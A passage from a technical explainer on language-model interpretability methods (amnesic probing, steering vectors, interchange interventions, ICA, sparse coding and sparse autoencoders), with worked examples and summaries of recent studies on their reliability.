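Probes found the boundaries of phrases far more often than guessing would, but removing this information didn't hurt the model's predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for prediction was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, since even a correlation of 0.8 wouldn't have been statistically significant. But the phrase boundaries alone show that a model can carry information that a probe can read but the model doesn't need for prediction.

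The largest drops are harder to interpret. Removing grammatical relations left only 30 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states, and removing random directions lowered accuracy almost as much. Removing the 12 broad parts of speech gave a much clearer result, with accuracy 28 points lower than after the random removal. When Elazar and colleagues restored the correct labels and retrained the output step, accuracy recovered almost completely for every property except grammatical relations.

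When the word to be predicted was hidden, as in BERT's training, normal accuracy was 57%. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered it to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55%. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% for conjunctions, but only from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. This makes sense because knowing that a missing word is a conjunction leaves few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. Removing phrase boundaries in this setting lowered accuracy by about a percentage point, so the claim that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries holds only for one layer and one way of running the model.

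An unchanged output can also mean that the model recovered what the researchers removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about the 12 parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, with the words still visible, probes for part of speech on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Those layers could rebuild it from other information, including non-linear traces that the projection left.

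### Adding an offset

Removal tests whether a model needs a property. Adding a vector tests whether changing the property is enough to change the output. For example, researchers might ask a model whether it would prefer $10 now or $100 in a week, and record one hidden state with the impatient answer filled in and another with the patient answer. The difference is an offset for short-sightedness. A steering vector *s* is the average of such offsets over many questions, and the researchers add it to the model's hidden states *h* as it answers new ones:

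$$s=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h_i^{+}-h_i^{-}\big),\qquad h\;\to\;h+\alpha s$$

Here *h*⁺ comes from the text with the wanted behavior, *h*⁻ comes from the text without it, and α sets the strength. This is the same arithmetic as adding *woman* minus *man* to *king*, except that the difference is averaged over many pairs. An early version used one pair, the hidden states for "Love" and "Hate".

The rest of the model then turns the altered state into an answer, a step that word analogies don't have. Researchers usually add *s* in a middle layer, and the later, non-linear layers can respond differently to each question. Adding *s* to the final hidden state instead would shift the log odds between two answers by the same amount for every question.

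The effect of steering varies a great deal. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that it depends more on the set of questions than on the model. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, computing each vector from 250 pairs and testing it on 500 other questions. The vectors worked on average, but they made the wanted answer less likely for about a third of the questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors.

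### Predicting which vectors work

Braun found two measures that predict steering success. One is the cosine similarity between the individual offsets and their average. The other is how far apart the two groups of hidden states lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread.

The first measure is closely related to the offset concentration score for word pairs. If *n* offsets all have length *L* and an average cosine of *c* with one another, their average has length

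$$\lVert s\rVert=L\sqrt{\tfrac1n+\big(1-\tfrac1n\big)c}\;\approx\;L\sqrt{c}$$

when *n* is large. For the behaviors that were easiest to steer, Braun found that the individual offsets were about twice as long as their average, and for the hardest more than four times as long. By this formula, the average cosine between offsets would be about 0.25 for the easiest behaviors and below 0.06 for the hardest. Even the best steering vectors thus come from offsets about as loosely parallel as those of inflections in word2vec.

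Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to six newer models and 38 sets of questions. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert s\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{+}+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_{-}}$$

The denominator is the sum of the variances of all the entries within each group. The ratio's correlation with the effect of steering was between 0.69 and 0.82 in every model, and 0.74 after adjusting for differences between question sets or between layers. All of these tests used multiple-choice questions, so they are weaker evidence about longer answers.

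Some vectors fail, according to Braun, because no single direction represents the behavior well. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors for the same behavior with cosines as low as 0.07 between them. Yet none worked consistently better than the others, and behaviors that were hard to steer with one were mostly hard to steer with all. Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest instead that the estimated direction misses the true one. In artificial data with a known direction, their ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the estimate matched that direction, and hardly at all with how much the underlying features overlapped. But they built a single true direction into these data, so the experiment can't rule out that some behaviors have none.

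Steering can also fail at hidden states where small changes have large and erratic effects on later layers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) attributes 10 to 27% of failures to such states. A steering vector that has no effect is weak evidence that the model ignores the property, since the direction, layer or strength may be wrong.

### Reading directions and writing directions

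A direction taken from a probe is a common source of such failures. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a continuous range of directions:

$$w_\lambda\;\propto\;(\Sigma_W+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average hidden states with and without the property, Σ_W is the covariance within the two groups, and *I* is the identity matrix. In the example with *king* at (0, 3), words of the same gender vary only vertically, with a variance of 2.25, and the formula gives the direction

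$$\Big(1,\;\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+2.25}\Big)$$

For small λ this approaches the probe's direction, (1, 0), and for large λ the offset, (1, 1).

Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models. Stronger steering has larger side effects, so they compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated sentences equally. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, the best directions for steering were at least as close to the difference between averages as the best directions for probing were. The exact best steering direction was less consistent. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference between averages, but much or all of this gain disappeared when the probe and the steering test used matched texts.

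Probes can also rely on directions that later layers barely respond to. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the greatest effect on later layers. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and the probes' directions became much better for steering. A failed attempt to steer with a probe's direction may therefore be stronger evidence about the probe than about the model.

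### Copying values between inputs

Most steering tests ask only whether the output moves the right way. An interchange intervention makes an exact prediction for each pair of inputs. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used this method to test whether networks that judge if one sentence follows from another work the way a given logical procedure does. For pronouns, the test might go like this:

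1. State a hypothesis, such as that the model stores the subject's gender and number separately and picks the pronoun from both.
2. Run the model on a sentence about a king and on another about several queens.
3. Copy the part of the hidden state that supposedly encodes gender from the second run into the first.
4. Check whether the model now continues with *she*. *He* would mean that the copied part has no effect, and *they* that it also carries number.

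The score is the share of pairs for which the model's output matches what the hypothesis predicts. Because the copied value comes from a real input, the experimenter doesn't have to choose a strength for the intervention. Copying sums between prompts about months and prompts about addition was a test of this kind.

The relevant part of a hidden state need not be a set of individual entries. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore copies the value along chosen directions. If the columns of *D* are perpendicular directions of length 1, the new state is

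$$h'=h_{\text{first}}+DD^{\mathsf T}\,(h_{\text{second}}-h_{\text{first}})$$

A program searches for the *D* that makes the most predictions come true. This search can find a property spread over many entries, but it can also find directions that produce the right output through a mechanism the model never otherwise uses.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) with a network that has three hidden units. An input *x* sets the first and third units to *x*, while the second is always 0. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals *x*. With an input of 1, the hidden state is (1, 0, 1). Copying the value along the diagonal of the first two units from a run with an input of 5 changes the state to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the network had received a 5. This happens even though the output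 ignores the first unit and the second is never active in normal use.

Copying both units in full exposes the problem, since the state becomes (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. Dropping the part of the direction that the output ignores is another check. That leaves only the second unit, which is 0 for both inputs, so copying it changes nothing.

The same thing can happen in a real language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a result from Makelov and colleagues in which copying along one learned direction in a feed-forward network lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while copying the network's whole output raised it by 8%. Although Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues have replied that such effects can still be meaningful, the effects are poor evidence of how the model produces its usual answers.

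Adding a steering vector carries the same risk, and the risk grows if the vector is strong enough to push the hidden state beyond anything ordinary text produces. Comparing it with a random vector of the same length shows whether the direction matters, but not whether the model ordinarily uses it. To establish that, researchers also need to show that the hidden state varies along the direction in ordinary text, and that the output changes accordingly when they copy in values along the direction from real inputs.

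## Decompositions found without labels

Computing an offset for gender requires chosen word pairs, and training a probe for latitude requires places with known coordinates, so neither can find a property that nobody thought to look for. Other methods break the vectors into parts without using labels, and people then work out what the parts mean. With no labels to fit, these methods need another rule for choosing one set of directions over another, and much of what they find depends on that rule.

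### Components of word embeddings

Principal component analysis finds the directions of largest variance, which in word embeddings are the strongest patterns in the co-occurrence table. A principal component needn't match a single concept, because it maximizes variance regardless of which concepts contribute to it. If two properties have equal variance, nothing in the method favors their own axes over a pair of axes halfway between them.

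Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, used independent component analysis (ICA) instead. If each row of *X* is a word's vector, the method computes

$$S=X\,W\,R$$

The matrix *W* rescales the space so that the variance is 1 in every direction, and *R* is a rotation that makes the columns of *S* as independent as possible. The program finds *R* by searching for axes along which the distribution of words is least like a bell curve, because a mixture of independent quantities is closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves.

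Suppose 1% of words concern cars and, independently, 1% concern Italy. On each topic's axis, most words share one value and a few lie far from it. Excess kurtosis, a standard measure of such outliers, is 95 on both axes and 0 for a bell curve. It is only 47.5 on an axis halfway between the two, so independent component analysis (ICA) picks the original axes. Variance alone could not identify them, because it is 1 on all three axes.

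Yamagiwa and colleagues applied independent component analysis (ICA) to 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors and labeled each resulting axis with its highest-scoring word. The word *ferrari* scored high on the axes for *cars* and *italian*, and *kurosawa* on those for *film* and *japanese*. To test whether each axis had a consistent theme, they added a random intruder to its top five words and divided the intruder's distance from the five by the distances among them. The ratio was 1.57 for ICA and 1.13 for principal components, where a higher ratio means the intruder stood out more.

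They also ran ICA separately on embeddings of seven languages and found similar axes in all of them, including axes for first names, plants and meals. They call these axes nearly universal, but a translation test suggests looser agreement. After they matched the axes using known translations, the nearest word to an English word was the right translation 19.5% of the time, averaged over five languages. The figure was 0.9% for principal components and 84.7% for a map fitted directly to translation pairs.

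When Yamagiwa and colleagues randomly stretched and rotated each language's vectors, the ICA score hardly changed, at 18.6%. ICA first rescales the space, which removes the effect of the stretching, but stretching does change the cosines between offsets.

### Word senses as weighted sums

ICA can't find more axes than the embedding has dimensions, and 300 axes are too few for all the topics in a language. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, dropped this limit in order to study ambiguous words. They extended their model of text as a wandering point and showed that a word's vector is approximately

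$$v_w\approx T\,m_w$$

where *m* is the average vector of the words that appear around *w*, and *T* is one matrix for the whole vocabulary. If *tie* appears *f*₁ times as clothing and *f*₂ times as a drawn match, its average context is a weighted average of the contexts for the two senses. Multiplying by *T* gives

$$v_{\text{tie}}\approx\frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{\text{clothing}}+\frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{\text{match}}$$

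where the vectors on the right are those that training would produce if each sense had its own spelling. For example, if the clothing sense is at (5, 0), the match sense is at (0, 5), and 60% of the uses concern clothing, *tie* is at (3, 2). A sense that makes up 2% of the uses has a weight of only 0.02 and is easily lost in noise.

Arora and colleagues tested the formula on artificially ambiguous words. They merged random pairs of words, as if one made-up word replaced both *banana* and *senate*, and trained vectors for the merged words. With 1,000 merged pairs, the GloVe vectors had an average cosine of 0.91 with the predicted sums. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was 0.77.

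Recovering unknown senses is harder, because (3, 2) is the sum of infinitely many pairs of vectors. The other words in the vocabulary narrow the choice, since *jacket* and *blouse* also need a clothing direction. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for about 2,000 shared directions *a*, which they call atoms, that minimize

$$\sum_w\Big\lVert v_w-\sum_{j}\alpha_{w,j}\,a_j\Big\rVert^2$$

with at most five nonzero weights α for each word. This is known as sparse coding. For *tie*, the words nearest to its five atoms included:

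- *trousers*, *blouse*, *waistcoat*
- *season*, *teams*, *league*
- *scoreline*, *goalless*, *equaliser*
- *wires*, *cables*, *wiring*
- *operatic*, *soprano*, *baritone*

Two of the atoms are about sport. The opera atom is a mistake, and the method often makes this kind of mistake in a word's last atom or two. The researchers set the limit of five atoms for every word, so the result doesn't show how many senses *tie* has. The atoms are topics rather than dictionary senses, of which English has far more than 2,000.

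The method still recovers many word senses. In one test, it had to pick an ambiguous word's true senses from a list of 20. When it gave four answers per word, 65% of them were right, and they covered 75% of the true senses. Non-native English speakers did about as well.

Shared components like these would also produce parallelograms. If *ferrari* were cars plus Italian, *toyota* cars plus Japanese, *fellini* film plus Italian, and *kurosawa* film plus Japanese, all with equal weights, then *ferrari* minus *toyota* would equal *fellini* minus *kurosawa*. Real weights vary from word to word, which is another reason offsets are only loosely parallel.

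### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder applies the same idea to the hidden states of a language model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace it to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. The main difference is that a small network, the encoder, computes the weights directly, which makes the method fast enough for hundreds of millions of hidden states. In the basic version, the encoder turns a hidden state *h* into weights *z*, and a decoder adds up directions *d* in those proportions:

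$$z=\max(0,\;W h+b),\qquad \hat h=\sum_i z_i\,d_i+c$$

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions to minimize

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first part of the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second is a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. The directions are fixed at length 1 because the program could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the weights and lengthening the directions. Newer versions keep only the largest weights instead of adding a penalty.

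A learned feature consists of a direction and an encoder rule that determines when the feature is active. There are usually many more features than dimensions, such as 73,728 features for hidden states with 2,304 entries. Sparsity, the preference for few active features, makes this possible. For example, the three directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87) in a plane add up to zero, so the point (−1, 1.73) can be described as twice the second direction or as three times the second plus one of each of the others. Only sparsity selects the first description, which uses one feature instead of three.

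The features have no labels during training. Afterwards, a language model usually reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a label describing it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, scored such descriptions with a standard test of whether they predict where the feature will be active in new text. The labels can still be wrong. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that picked out Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

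Hidden states depend on context, so the senses of *bank* needn't be mixed as they are in a word embedding. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues therefore propose judging autoencoders by whether their features separate such senses. They found that attention and the deeper layers help the model separate them.

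### Parallelograms among learned features

If features correspond to concepts, the features for *man*, *woman*, *king* and *queen* might form a parallelogram. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such shapes without specifying any relations. They computed the difference between every pair of feature directions and clustered the differences, but found mostly noise.

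To find out why, they examined early-layer hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, using words from known relations, and found that the strongest component of the differences tracked word length. *Austria* is one letter longer than *Vienna*, while *Switzerland* is seven longer than *Bern*. Suppose both steps from country to capital are 5 along a meaningful axis, and a second coordinate records the change in length. The offsets are then (5, −1) and (5, −7), with a cosine of 0.73. Without the second coordinate, they are parallel.

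Li and colleagues removed such distractions with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions along which different relations are far apart compared with the spread within each relation. The parallelograms became much clearer. But the method requires each word pair to be labeled with its relation, and it was applied to hidden states rather than learned features. It would also tighten the groups somewhat if the labels were scrambled, because it chooses directions that separate whatever groups it is given. The result supports the earlier finding that meaning and spelling occupy different subspaces, but not the claim that autoencoders discover parallelograms without labels.

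The features did show a coarser pattern. Li and colleagues grouped features that tend to be active in the same stretches of text, such as passages of computer code or mathematics. A classifier could predict a feature's group from its direction far better than from a random direction.

### Different runs, different features

Sparse autoencoders start from random weights, so two trained on the same data can learn different features. By contrast, subtracting *king* from *queen* always gives the same offset once the word vectors are fixed, and ridge regression, the method behind many linear probes, has only one solution for a given set of labels. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both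 matched those of a single feature in the other autoencoder, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia 160M and 30% for the much larger Llama 3 8B.

Some of the unshared features had accurate descriptions, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses features that people would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way of dividing up the space rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

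The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how much text it is trained on. Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on less text with one designed for 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features matched after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already nearly as good after 5 million. Accurate reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a particular set of features is the right one.

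Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Under a looser rule that compared only the decoder directions, a feature reappeared 75% of the time on average. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even after adjusting for how often each kind is active. The unstable features more often responded to punctuation or word fragments.

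As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same subspace in every run, so they aren't simply noise. Different sets of features can span the same subspace. Any two perpendicular directions describe every point in a plane, for example, so one run may learn (1, 0) and (0, 1) while another learns (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Claims about such a subspace are therefore safer than claims about the individual directions in it.

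### Random directions and simple probes

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with some directions appearing far more often than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

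For real language models, where nobody knows the true directions, researchers trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. These scored about as well as normal autoencoders on the quality of their descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits to the model's output (0.73 against 0.72).

The mildest restriction, which keeps each direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, still lets these autoencoders learn a good deal. For example, a direction made of 0.8 times a random unit vector and 0.6 times a meaningful one perpendicular to it satisfies the restriction, yet has a cosine of 0.6 with the meaningful one. A purely random direction in 2,304 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Even so, the small gaps show that the usual scores can't be used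 to tell whether a feature's exact direction is right.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether the features at least make better probes. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines, and worked mostly with hidden states from Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they picked the features whose activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples and trained a linear probe on them. They then added these probes to a set of ordinary methods, chose the best method on validation data, and checked whether having the extra probes to choose from improved results on new examples.

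On average, feature probes didn't outperform ordinary linear probes, even when training examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. They did worse when some labels were wrong, and often when the test texts differed from the training texts. In normal conditions, they did better on only 2.2% of the tasks. One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 in French because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. It was closer to a detector for an English phrase than for the concept its label suggested.

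The features also helped the researchers find faults in the datasets. In one, text written by an AI usually ended with a period and human text with a space. The researchers could also find this fault with ordinary probes by looking at which words the probes responded to most. However, all these tests have a known target, which is where labeled methods should do best. The tests don't measure how useful a list of candidates is when nobody knows what to look for.

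### Curved concepts in pieces

A sparse autoencoder can represent a circle of weekdays with four features, even though each feature is a straight direction. If the features point east, north, west and south, they can reach every point on the circle with at most two active at a time. The autoencoder could instead use a separate feature for each day. Both solutions reconstruct the circle, but no single feature in the second shows that Monday is next to Tuesday.

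Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested five designs on Llama 3.1 8B with concepts such as days, colors, temperatures and years. They found a mixture of the two solutions, which they call dilution. Reconstructing a concept took many more features than the dimensions it occupies, and the features' ranges overlapped. When the concept was years, some features responded to the decade, while others responded to the last digit and so were active every tenth year.

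This offers another explanation for the differences between runs, since many sets of overlapping pieces cover the same curve equally well. It also makes the pieces hard to put back together. Engels and colleagues had found circles by grouping features with similar directions, but neighboring pieces of a curve needn't point the same way. Bhalla and colleagues instead recorded whether each feature was active (*s* = 1) or not (*s* = −1) and fitted the model

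$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The values *h* account for how often each feature is active. A large positive *J* means that two features tend to be active together, and a large negative *J* means that they tend to exclude each other, as features for Monday and Tuesday would.

These values clearly separated colors, days and temperatures (three features each), while the cosines between directions did not. This need not contradict Li and colleagues, whose groups were broad topics rather than positions on one curve. The method also found a structure nobody had specified, which encodes how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Bhalla and colleagues still call the method a workaround, because features with mixed roles blur the groups.

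### Compared with offsets and probes

| | Offset arithmetic | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose beforehand | Word pairs | A property and labeled examples | The number of features and how sparse they should be |
| People or models add afterwards | Nothing | Nothing | A description of each feature |
| Repeated on the same vectors | Same offset | Same direction, with ridge regression | Often different features |
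| A circular concept | Arithmetic fails | Can recover a position but hide the shape | Usually splits it among many features |

The main advantage of a decomposition over offsets is that it can suggest properties that nobody had listed and that have no obvious word pairs. It can also separate several properties in one vector, as with the senses of *tie*, before anyone interprets a difference between two vectors.

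A sparse autoencoder can't confirm that a model's vectors are built from feature directions, because the method assumes they are. Lee and colleagues point out that much of the work on sparse autoencoders relies on the linear representation hypothesis rather than testing it. An autoencoder will produce a list of features for almost any set of vectors. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders trained on language models with random weights still produced features with plausible descriptions.

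A feature, like an offset or a probe's direction, may reflect vocabulary rather than a concept, and only an intervention can show whether it affects the output. Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they increased its activity, the model's answers shifted toward the bridge. Other features need the same test, even when their descriptions fit the text in which they are active.
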